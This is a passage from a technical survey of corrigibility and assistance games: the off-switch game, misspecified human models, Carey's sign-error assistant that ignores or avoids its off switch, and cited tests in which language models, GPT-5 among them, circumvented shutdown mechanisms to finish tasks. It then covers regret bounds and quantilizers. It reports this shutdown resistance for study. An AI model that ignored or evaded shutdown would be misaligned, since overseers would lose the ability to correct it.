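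Suppose a household assistant could throw out a box of old papers. That is worth 10 if the person has no use for them (probability 0.6) and −20 if she needs them (probability 0.4). Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and deferring to a rational person is worth 6. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, also allow for a person who sometimes decides wrongly. If she does so 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth

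0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6

This is still much better than acting or leaving the box alone.

Now suppose the assistant wrongly gives the bad case a probability of only 0.01. It calculates an average value of 9.7 for acting and 8.89 for deferring, because it expects her to veto a good action far more often than she prevents a bad one. So it throws out the papers without asking. The true averages are still −2 for acting and 4.6 for deferring, so its overconfidence leaves her worse off by 6.6 on average.

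If she never made mistakes, even this assistant would ask, since deferring would be worth 9.9 to it. With her 10 per cent error rate, it asks only if it gives the bad case a probability above 1/19, or about 5 per cent. The guarantee, which holds for a rational person if the assistant has any doubt at all, therefore requires a minimum level of doubt when the person is fallible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a person whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

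Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override)

The slope is how fast her probability of approving rises with U, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if overrides happened at random. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer, as when a driverless car is taking a toddler to nursery and the child tries to switch it off.

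Designers could make an assistant less certain than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. However, Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is only boundedly rational, a robot must model its uncertainty about her utility, rather than rely on a single best estimate, in order to remain under her supervision.

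### How data can make the assistant certain of something false

An assistant that starts with the right probabilities can still become overconfident if it learns using a wrong model of the person, as happened with the traveller who booked whatever the website listed first. Suppose an assistant has records of ten earlier requests to throw out a person's papers. It assumes that she approves 90 per cent of requests if she has no use for old papers and 10 per cent if she needs them. In fact she needs them, but she approves 70 per cent of requests out of habit, without looking in the box.

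Seven approvals and three refusals raise the odds that she has no use for the papers from 1.5:1 to nearly 10,000:1. The assistant now sees no point in asking, and it would have stopped asking as soon as approvals outnumbered refusals by two.

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this is how Bayesian inference behaves in general. Under mild conditions, if none of the hypotheses is true, the probability concentrates on whichever is closest to the truth in KL divergence. After n observations, the log-odds of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 have grown by about

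n × (divergence of 2 − divergence of 1)

Here the divergences from her real behaviour are 0.15 for "no use for them" and 1.03 for "needs them". Neither hypothesis describes her well, but the first is closer, so the assistant becomes certain of it. The same would happen if the assistant had no model of her beliefs and she approved because she thought the boxes contained only junk.

The assistant can become certain of her preferences before there is clear evidence that its model fits badly, so a bad fit may not warn it in time. Under its model, if she had no use for the papers, she would still approve seven or fewer of ten requests about 7 per cent of the time. A statistical test would therefore give little reason to reject the model at that stage, even though the assistant is already extremely confident.

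### The problem of fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a related objection to relying on uncertainty. An assistant that defers because people know more about its goal would do even better to learn the goal by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. A contributor to the discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find this objection compelling but agrees that the uncertainty matters only while there is information left to gain.

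One answer is that the assistant no longer needs to defer at that point, because if it has correctly learned that the person needs her papers, it will leave them alone without asking. On this view, which a commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues for, the real danger is a wrong human model or a prior that excludes her true preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but not about whether people want the paperclips.

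This answer seems right, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the assistant's model is wrong, and in those cases full updating can remove the assistant's reason to obey.

Uncertainty that no amount of data can resolve doesn't keep the assistant safe either. For example, an assistant might never learn whether a person picks what she likes or what she dislikes. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it learns nothing from her decision to switch it off, so it has no reason to wait for that decision.

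### A sign error and an off switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of how a programming error can affect an assistant that is otherwise appropriately uncertain. In the example, there are two equally common types of people. A risky option is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, while a safe option is worth 1 to everyone. The assistant doesn't know which type it is working for, but its prior is correct. In 10 per cent of cases, its code contains a sign error that assigns the risky option a value of 54 for the second type.

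The faulty assistant is unsure whether the risky option is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1. No answer from the person could change its choice, so it ignores her instructions. As a result, she gets −50 in 5 per cent of cases. Even with the best possible results in the other cases, her average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then gives the person an off switch and tries several designs. The table shows what she can achieve with the best instructions.

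| Design | What the faulty assistant does when she wants it off | Her best average result |
|---|---|---|
| It decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The switch is hard-wired | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Hard-wired, but it can avoid the switch | Avoids it | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working assistant | 0 |
| The same, with compensation for what it loses by shutting down, when avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
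| The same, when avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids it | Negative |

The last two rows differ only in whether a detour has a small penalty or a small benefit, so this kind of compensation is not a reliable safeguard. Carey also argues that an assistant can't be uncertain about everything that might matter, because Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Carey instead proposes a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, together with an incentive for the assistant to keep it. The examples are tiny and the chance of a sign error is invented, so they don't show how often such failures would happen. But they show that uncertainty about one part of the reward function does not protect against an error in another.

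### Missing features and superfluous ones

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and decides whether to follow it. If its model is right, a robot that infers the person's preferences from her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if she isn't perfectly rational. It has to disobey some orders to gain this advantage. In the long run, it can gain more when her decisions are worse.

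A wrong model can reverse the advantage. Suppose a person orders a car to take a longer road because of the view, but the car's model includes only time and cost. No weighting of time and cost would make the longer road the best choice, so the car treats her order as a mistake and takes the short road. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and the person could be better off with a robot that always obeyed.

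Superfluous features had the opposite effect: the robot obeys more often than it would with the right model, because it can find more reasons why an order might make sense. It still learns the true preferences eventually, because they are among the possibilities it considers. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

A richer set of hypotheses about behaviour can help in the same way. In the example of the papers, we could add the hypothesis that the person approves 70 per cent of requests whatever is in the boxes. After ten requests, the records favour this over "no use for them" by less than 5 to 1, but after a hundred similar requests they favour it by nearly 5 million to 1. The assistant then treats her approvals as uninformative. Acting is worth −2 on average and asking is worth 0.7 × −2 = −1.4, so it leaves the box alone.

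This works only if someone thinks to include the habit. Richer models also have a drawback, since a more flexible reward function makes errors about the discount factor more dangerous.

An assistant can look for signs that its model is incomplete instead of trying to include every relevant feature. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys its first ten orders and checks each one separately. It estimates which preferences would make that order most probable, then checks whether it would follow the order if it had those preferences. If its model includes enough relevant features, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot obeys from then on. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and reduced them very little when they weren't.

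The test assumes that errors in the model show up as orders the robot can't explain. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It therefore predicts the person's orders perfectly, but whenever it acts on its own it performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the test and then ignore every order to shut down. Similarly, if the person in the earlier example approved 90 per cent of requests out of habit, her behaviour would fit the wrong hypothesis exactly, and no test based on her approvals could reveal the mistake.

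### Small changes to the game

The case for deference also depends on the details of the off-switch game. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave change three of the game's assumptions: that it has only one round, that the person is rational, and that asking her carries no penalty.

In a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, a robot has a reason to stay on even after the person tells it to shut down. It learns from the order that the first action was bad, but the second may be good, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second. Letting the person reply "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, because a rational person would ask the robot to wait if the second action were worth trying.

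The other two assumptions are harder to repair. People make more mistakes when they judge long and complicated plans, which gives the robot more reason to ignore them. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask far more often. Even a small penalty per question can stop it from asking. The overconfident assistant expects to gain only 0.2 by asking a person who never makes mistakes, so it won't ask if the penalty is higher than that.

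Freedman and Gleave suggest that these failures may be fairly mild, because the robots in their examples mostly pause or wait for more information instead of carrying out an action the person has just refused. That is reassuring about the changes they study, but not about Carey's faulty assistant, which carries out the harmful action.

Private information can also make deference less attractive, even if the person is rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that writes code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

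| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because she can infer from a question that the code is modern.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if she can see only the first digit of the version number, but should run one type of code without asking if she can see all of it. She benefits from the change, as the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference if the messages are too limited. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again.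 In the first example, she would then know exactly when to approve, and the average would be 2.

Running code without asking benefits her only if the assistant has the right payoffs. If legacy code did serious damage on version 2.0, with a payoff of −11 instead of −1, the policy that looked best would average −0.75. Full communication therefore seems better than letting the assistant work out for itself when to skip the question.

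In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) criticises the game's assumptions about how an assistant reasons. An assistant that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misled. An assistant may also avoid information if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general.

Even an ideal Bayesian assistant may not defer to a person whose answers can be misleading. In Neth's example, an assistant thinks the value of a hotel booking to the person is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while deferring is worth 40.5 if the person's answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If the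 assistant were free to override her answer, asking would do no harm by its own estimate, but above the same error rate it would book even if she refused.

This may be sensible if the assistant's prior is reasonable. But Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to avoid the need to specify people's preferences correctly in advance, and specifying the right prior over preferences is presumably just as hard.

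### Making deference a separate priority

Another approach is to make the assistant value deference for its own sake, so that its deference doesn't depend on its doubts. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ("corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown) gives an assistant five goals in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these goals, with weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh the goals above it.

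For the first goal, the assistant gets +1 if it waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. Suppose this goal has a weight of 83, and the task has a weight of 1 and is worth between −20 and 20. If the other goals don't favour either option, the overconfident assistant now values throwing out the papers at 9.7 − 83 = −73.3 and asking first at 8.89 + 83 = 91.89. It would ask first whatever it believed about the papers. A wrong model of the person can't change this, because whether the assistant waited doesn't depend on what the person wants.

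Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown instructions absolute priority over tasks, but they warn that this priority is hard to learn from preference data. They cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence. A priority that designers only state is therefore much weaker than the one in Nayebi's theorem, where the assistant actually maximises an objective that includes the priority.

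Nayebi allows for some error in learning the goals. In a single round, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error. But that total includes the largest error in any possible history, so the estimate has to be close in every history, as in the strictest regret bound.

The theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive. Its conditions on the weights can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/11, and few useful assistants could discount the future that heavily.

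Deference also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can do harm on average and that a beneficial one need not be corrigible. He shows that his own assistant leaves the person no worse off on average than immediate shutdown would, but he assumes that she stops it whenever its action would be worse than shutdown, given what she knows, and that immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average. The person who approves 70 per cent of requests without looking violates the first assumption. If she needs her papers, she still loses an average of 14 per box with an assistant that always asks, compared with 20 with one that never asks.

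Always asking may also make people worse at answering. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. Someone who lived with it would probably soon approve everything out of habit. An assistant that asks only in unfamiliar situations would need less of her attention, and some methods of this kind have formal bounds on the risk of catastrophe.

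## What can be guaranteed for every preference in a known set?

If a person's preferences lie in a known set, an assistant can limit how many serious mistakes it makes, how much she loses in total, or how far it falls short of her own choices. These guarantees hold whichever preferences in the set are hers, so the assistant doesn't need a trustworthy estimate of them. The guarantees may fail if her preferences lie outside the set.

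### Learning from mistakes

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an assistant that does one task after another for the same person. Unlike in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee, her preferences stay the same. The tasks can differ in any way, and an opponent may choose them. The assistant knows part of the reward in each task, such as points for parking a car, but not the rest, such as her concern for other drivers. If the assistant's action is worse than her best one by more than a tolerance ε, she notices and shows it what she would have done.

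With one unknown, the assistant can use a binary search. Suppose a balcony is worth θ to a traveller, where θ is between −1 and 1, and hotels charge different prices for one. The assistant books a balcony if the price is below the middle of the range it still considers possible. After a mistake, it knows that θ is on the other side of the middle, so it discards half the range. With θ = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, the search could go like this:

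| Price | Middle of the range | Assistant books a balcony? | Loss | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | No | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | No | 0.05 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.615 | 0.625 | Yes | 0.015 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.58 | 0.5625 | No | 0.02 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

The middle is now about 0.594, so no later booking can lose her more than 0.01. For other values of θ there can be at most seven mistakes, because after seven the range is less than 0.02 wide.

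### Why the mistakes run out

Now suppose there are d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. Every action has d features, whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and its value is (θ + R)·x, where x is the list of features, θ the hidden weights and R the known ones. Amin and colleagues use the ellipsoid algorithm, a standard method from optimisation:

1. Draw the smallest ellipsoid that contains every possible θ, and call its centre c.
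2. In each task, take the action that would be best if c were the true θ.
3. After a mistake, subtract the features of the assistant's action from those of the person's action, and call the result v. Discard every θ for which (θ − c)·v is negative.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, and continue from its centre.

The third step never discards the true weights θ*. The assistant thought its own action was at least as good as hers, so (c + R)·v ≤ 0. Her action was really better by more than ε, so (θ* + R)·v > ε. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

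(θ* − c)·v > ε

Each new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the one before. With ten weights, every mistake therefore removes at least 4.4 per cent of the volume. (It doesn't remove half, because the new ellipsoid has to bulge out around the half that is left.)

The volume can't shrink forever, because weights very close to θ* always survive. For any discarded θ, (θ − c)·v is negative, so (θ* − θ)·v is also greater than ε. The absolute values in v add up to at most 2, so at least one weight in θ must differ from the true one by more than ε/2. Even if θ* is in a corner of the allowed range, the surviving region contains a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. After M mistakes it has fallen by a factor of at least e^(M/(2(d+1))), and therefore

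M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

This is the O(d² log(d/ε)) bound. With ten weights and ε = 0.01, it allows 1,571 mistakes.

No method can avoid all mistakes. An opponent can ask about each weight in turn, always setting the task so that the weight is equally likely to be above or below the threshold that decides the right action. Any assistant then gets about half of the questions wrong, and each pass through the weights only halves the remaining ranges. The lower bound on mistakes is therefore proportional to d log(1/ε), or roughly 33 in the same example.

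An assistant that can choose the tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. It can search for all the weights at once, so the number grows only with log(1/ε), however many weights there are. It also learns θ itself, which may never happen when someone else chooses the tasks.

### What the count leaves out

Like Fern and colleagues' limit on refused offers, this bound limits the number of mistakes but not how bad each one is. In the balcony example, the loss of 0.5 counts the same as the loss of 0.015. Losses of ε or less don't count, although a million losses of 0.01 add up to 10,000.

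The person also has to notice every mistake. Amin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, because she only has to say whether the action was good enough, and a flaw she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That may be right for a bumpy car ride, but not for a security hole she misses when reviewing code.

The traveller's demonstrations must also be optimal. Suppose that after the first mistake in the table, a hotel offers a balcony for 0.4. The assistant rightly books it, but the traveller misreads the price and shows that she would have declined. The assistant discards every θ above 0.5. It will then refuse every balcony that costs between 0.5 and 0.6, and further corrections can't change this. If she demonstrates one sampled course of events instead of her whole policy, the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

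### Limiting the total loss

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total loss, instead of the number of mistakes, in a closely related problem. In its example, a junior doctor recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what a senior doctor chooses. A treatment's value is a weighted sum of d attributes, where the weights and the attributes each form a vector of length at most 1. Gupta and colleagues prove that the total loss stays below 13√d, however many patients there are.

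With ten attributes, the limit is about 41. A single recommendation can lose at most 2, so at most 20 can be that bad. Until 2026, the known limits for unrestricted choices grew either with the number of tasks or exponentially with the number of attributes. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) gave the first limit proportional to √d, but with a constant of about two million. Sakaue notes that the result doesn't guarantee a finite number of mistakes, since ever smaller ones could continue forever.

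No method can guarantee an expected total loss below √d. Suppose each of the d weights is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and each task requires guessing the sign of a different weight. Each guess is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong guess loses 2/√d, so the expected total loss after d tasks is √d.

The person has to respond in every task, but she doesn't have to choose perfectly. If each of her choices is at least as good as the recommendation, the limit still applies to the loss measured against her choices. This guarantee is weak for someone who accepts whatever the assistant recommends, because her choices are then the same as the recommendations and the measured loss is always zero.

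In a later paper, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, allows her choices to be worse than the recommendation. If they lose D in total compared with the best ones, the assistant's additional loss is at most a constant times

√d + d^(1/4) · √D

With 16 attributes, D = 10,000 and the constant set to 1, the assistant loses at most 204 more than the person does. The bound requires no model of why she makes mistakes, so it also holds for systematic biases. But an assistant that only has to match a biased person may repeat her biases.

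If a person's choices imply that she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, at least one of those choices must be wrong. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) use such cycles to decide when to discard what the assistant has learned and start again. With up to C wrong demonstrations, the total loss is at most proportional to (C + 1) d log d. The method works for a restricted class of choices, such as picking five items from a list.

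### Doing at least as well as the person

An assistant can also aim to match or beat the person's own behaviour for every preference in the set. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated this as a game. The assistant chooses a policy ψ, and an opponent then chooses the weights w that make this policy look worst compared with hers. Let μ(ψ) be the policy's expected discounted total of each feature, and μ_E the same for the person. The best result the assistant can guarantee is

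v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. v* is never negative, because the assistant could copy the person.

Suppose a woman's driving scores 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for safety. The assistant has a fast policy that scores 1 for speed and 0.4 for safety, and a careful one that scores 0.5 and 1. If it drives fast on 55 per cent of trips and carefully on the rest, it averages about 0.77 for speed and 0.67 for safety. Each is about 0.17 higher than her own score, so on average she is better off however she weighs speed against safety. But every trip is worse than her own driving in one respect, because the fast trips are less safe and the careful ones are slower.

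The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then raises the weights of the features on which this policy compares badly with the person's behaviour, finds the best policy for the new weights, and repeats. At the end, it picks one of these policies at random. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough demonstrations, the expected return from this random choice is at least the person's return plus v*, minus a small error.

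The theorem requires no human model because it depends only on what her behaviour achieves, not on why she behaves that way. In a driving simulation, one demonstrator drove fast without caring about collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. A method that imitated this demonstrator had just as many, while Syed and Schapire's method had 0.5 per second at the same speed. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Syed and Schapire's method drove faster than this demonstrator and had no collisions. It did just as well with no demonstrator, so this improvement came from the information that collisions are bad.

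If that knowledge is wrong, the guarantee can fail. For example, a passenger who gets carsick may dislike speed, which puts her preferences outside a set that treats speed as good. But if some weighting still comes within ε of her true rewards in every state, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), the same as the earlier bound for estimates that are close everywhere. The designer can also add the negative of every feature, so that each one may be good or bad, but then v* is always zero and the assistant can only imitate her.

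### Maximin return and minimax regret

Without a demonstrator to compare with, a cautious assistant can choose the action with the best worst-case value (maximin return) or the one with the smallest worst-case regret (minimax regret). Suppose an assistant is planning a day out for someone who likes either hiking or museums, and it doesn't know which.

| Plan | Value if she likes hiking | Value if she likes museums | Lowest value | Highest regret |
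|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 4 | 4 | **4** | 6 |
| Short walk | 8 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Mountain hike | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The maximin-return choice is the museum, which is worth 4 whatever she likes. The minimax-regret choice is the short walk, because someone who likes hiking would lose 6 by going to the museum, while nobody in the set would lose more than 2 by going for the walk.

Minimax regret fits what an assistant can learn from behaviour better than maximin return does. Suppose we add 5 to all three values for someone who likes museums. Her choices would stay the same, so the assistant couldn't detect the change. Her regrets would also stay the same, so minimax regret would pick the same option as before. But maximin return would switch from the museum to the walk, which would now have the highest worst-case value, 8. Syed and Schapire's rule also avoids this problem, because subtracting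 the person's own return cancels the 5. However, minimax regret still depends on how we scale the values for different preferences.

Now suppose her true preferences are outside the set because she hates crowds. The museum is worth −20 to her, the crowded short walk −10, and the empty mountain path 5. Maximin return chose the museum and guaranteed her at least 4, but she gets −20. Minimax regret chose the walk and guaranteed a regret of at most 2, but her regret is 15. The guarantees cover only preferences in the set, so the losses can be arbitrarily large for preferences outside it. It is easy to make the set too small by leaving out an attribute, such as crowds.

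### What a larger set costs

A larger set protects against more errors, but it makes the assistant more cautious and less useful. If we add the person who hates crowds to the set, both rules recommend the mountain hike, even to someone who likes museums, because she might hate crowds. The guaranteed value falls from 4 to 1, and the limit on regret rises from 2 to 3.

We could also add someone who is afraid of heights, for whom the museum is worth 4, the walk 3 and the hike −30. Every plan is now terrible for somebody, so both rules recommend staying at home if that is worth 0 to everyone. An assistant that protects everyone in a large enough set may do nothing, even if almost everyone would have enjoyed the walk.

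Learning from the person's choices can shrink the set again, but this takes longer when the set starts out large. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) gives a bound on the total loss that depends on the size of the set. If the set contains every reward function that a neural network of a given depth can represent with bounded parameters, the bound grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the guarantee would probably be worthless in practice.

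### Ignoring unlikely preferences

Some preferences are possible but very unlikely given what the person has done. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) bounds the loss for the preferences that hold most of the probability, instead of for every preference. The method draws many reward functions from the assistant's belief after it has seen the demonstrations and calculates a policy's regret under each. It then reports roughly the 95th percentile of these regrets, with a margin for sampling error.

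In one test, a simulated driver gave a single demonstration of safe driving, changing lanes at random but never hitting anything. Brown and Niekum then compared the bounds on the loss for three other policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
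| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy as the most dangerous because it allows that the driver might care mainly about which lane she is in, and the safe policy uses the lanes differently than she does. Her demonstration makes that preference very unlikely, so the percentile bound ranks the policies correctly. Guarding against every conceivable preference can therefore lead to a choice that is worse as well as less useful.

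The percentile bounds are also much tighter. In a set of navigation tasks, the bound after one demonstration averaged 0.94, and the true loss was below the bound in 98 per cent of cases. An older theoretical bound was 143, even though no policy could lose more than 10. Lowering it to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations. An assistant can use the percentile bound to choose its actions. When a demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much, the policy that minimised the bound avoided red, while the policy based on the most likely rewards took more risk. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to decide which demonstrations to ask for.

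But these bounds still depend on the human model, because the model determines which preferences seem unlikely. Brown and Niekum tested a demonstrator who acted at random 20 per cent of the time. When the assistant assumed that she was almost perfectly rational, with the equivalent of β = 50, the bounds were often lower than the true loss. With values above 1 and up to 10, they were highly accurate. An assistant that overestimates the person's rationality is therefore likely to underestimate its worst-case loss.

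### Training for the worst outcomes

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It builds on a form of training in which a model's answers compete with rival answers, and a preference model estimates how often people would prefer each one. This training normally maximises the average win rate. Suppose one answer wins 60 per cent of the time against each of four equally common rivals, while another wins 80 per cent of the time against three of them and never against the fourth. Both average 60 per cent. The paper replaces the average with a measure of risk, such as the average win rate over the worst quarter of cases, which is 60 per cent for the first answer and 0 for the second.

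They prove that, for suitable measures of risk, a single model can still learn by competing with itself. It needs more data as the measure concentrates on rarer outcomes. Moving from the worst quarter of outcomes to the worst eighth multiplies their bound on the data needed by about four, other things being equal.

In the experiments, a model won if its answer was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of a random set of prompts, the best risk-sensitive version won 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the same method trained on averages. Horwitz and colleagues also used an AI judge to estimate how often people would prefer the answers, and found no significant loss on average.

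If this holds up, caution may sometimes be possible in practice without lowering the average score. But no policy can beat the average of one that maximises it, so the lack of a drop suggests that ordinary training had not found the best policy, or that the drop was too small to detect. The evidence is also thin, because the tail results come from only 100 prompts, with margins of error of about ten points on either figure. Some of the risk-sensitive versions did worse than the ordinary one on the most harmful prompts. The method also protects against rare results that the preference model scores as bad. If that model is wrong about what people want, a policy can score well even in its worst cases and still give people answers they would reject.

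## What can be guaranteed when no estimate of preferences can be trusted?

Even if no estimate of a person's preferences can be trusted, an assistant can be guaranteed to do at most a known multiple of the harm that some trusted behaviour does, or to do nearly as well as a helper it can ask. These guarantees are only as good as the trusted behaviour or the helper, and they can require the assistant to give up a lot of performance or ask a great many questions.

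### Picking from the best of trusted behaviour

Taylor's quantilizer uses an estimate of value without fully optimizing for it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains that the quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people usually take. It then ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted behaviour.

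Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Dropping everything outside the top fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies no probability by more than 1/q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted behaviour, even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions cause it.

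Suppose an assistant trades shares for a saver, and the trusted distribution consists of trades that cautious brokers make. One in 1,000 of these trades would ruin her. If we count ruin as a cost of 1, the baseline expected cost is 0.001, and the quantilizer's expected cost with q = 0.01 is at most 0.1. It reaches this limit if every ruinous trade ranks in the top 1 per cent by estimated profit, because ruinous trades then make up a tenth of that group. An assistant that always chose the trade with the highest estimated profit could ruin her with its first trade.

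A larger q is safer but less profitable. If estimated profits are normally distributed, picking from the top 10 per cent gives an average of 1.75 standard deviations above the brokers' mean, and picking from the top 1 per cent gives 2.67. Moving from 10 to 1 per cent therefore multiplies the risk by ten and raises the estimated gain over the brokers' mean by about half. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost has a higher estimated profit.

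### When the factor of 1/q is not enough

The limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk grows with repeated use. Over 100 trades, the brokers would have a 10 per cent chance of ruining the saver. A quantilizer with a 10 per cent chance of ruining her on each trade would almost certainly do so over the same 100 trades.

A quantilizer can raise the risk of harm by more than a factor of 1/q when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose two trades are harmless separately but ruinous one after the other, and each makes up 1 per cent of what brokers do. Brokers who chose each trade independently would make this pair once in 10,000 times. If each trade is at the top of the ranking when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes both every time, which raises the risk by a factor of 1/q².

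Choosing once among whole plans brings the factor back to 1/q but loses most of the benefit. With 100 independent trades, choosing from the top 1 per cent of plans gains an average of only 0.27 standard deviations per trade, compared with 2.67 when each trade is chosen separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.

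A poor baseline can make the limit useless. If 2 per cent of the brokers' trades were ruinous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have a limit of 2, even though the saver can't lose more than 1. The baseline also has to reflect what people knew when they acted. A doctor may safely prescribe penicillin to half her patients because she checks for allergies. If an assistant can't see the allergy records and knows only how often she prescribes it, the relevant baseline is prescribing penicillin to half the patients at random, which is far more dangerous.

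It is also unclear where a suitable distribution would come from. A very accurate prediction of what one person will do next puts nearly all the probability on a single action, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. According to a comment in a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, training a quantilizer is an open problem.

The requirement that costs are never negative matters too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into a part that the estimate includes and a part that it omits. Suppose a tenth of the brokers' trades have an omitted benefit of 1, another tenth have an omitted harm of 1, and the rest have neither. The omitted part averages zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might pick only the harmful trades and lose 1 each time. Carey proved that if omitted benefits can be at most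 c, and the trusted behaviour loses at most k on average through the omitted part, the quantilizer can lose up to

k/q + c(1 − q)/q

through it. If omitted benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

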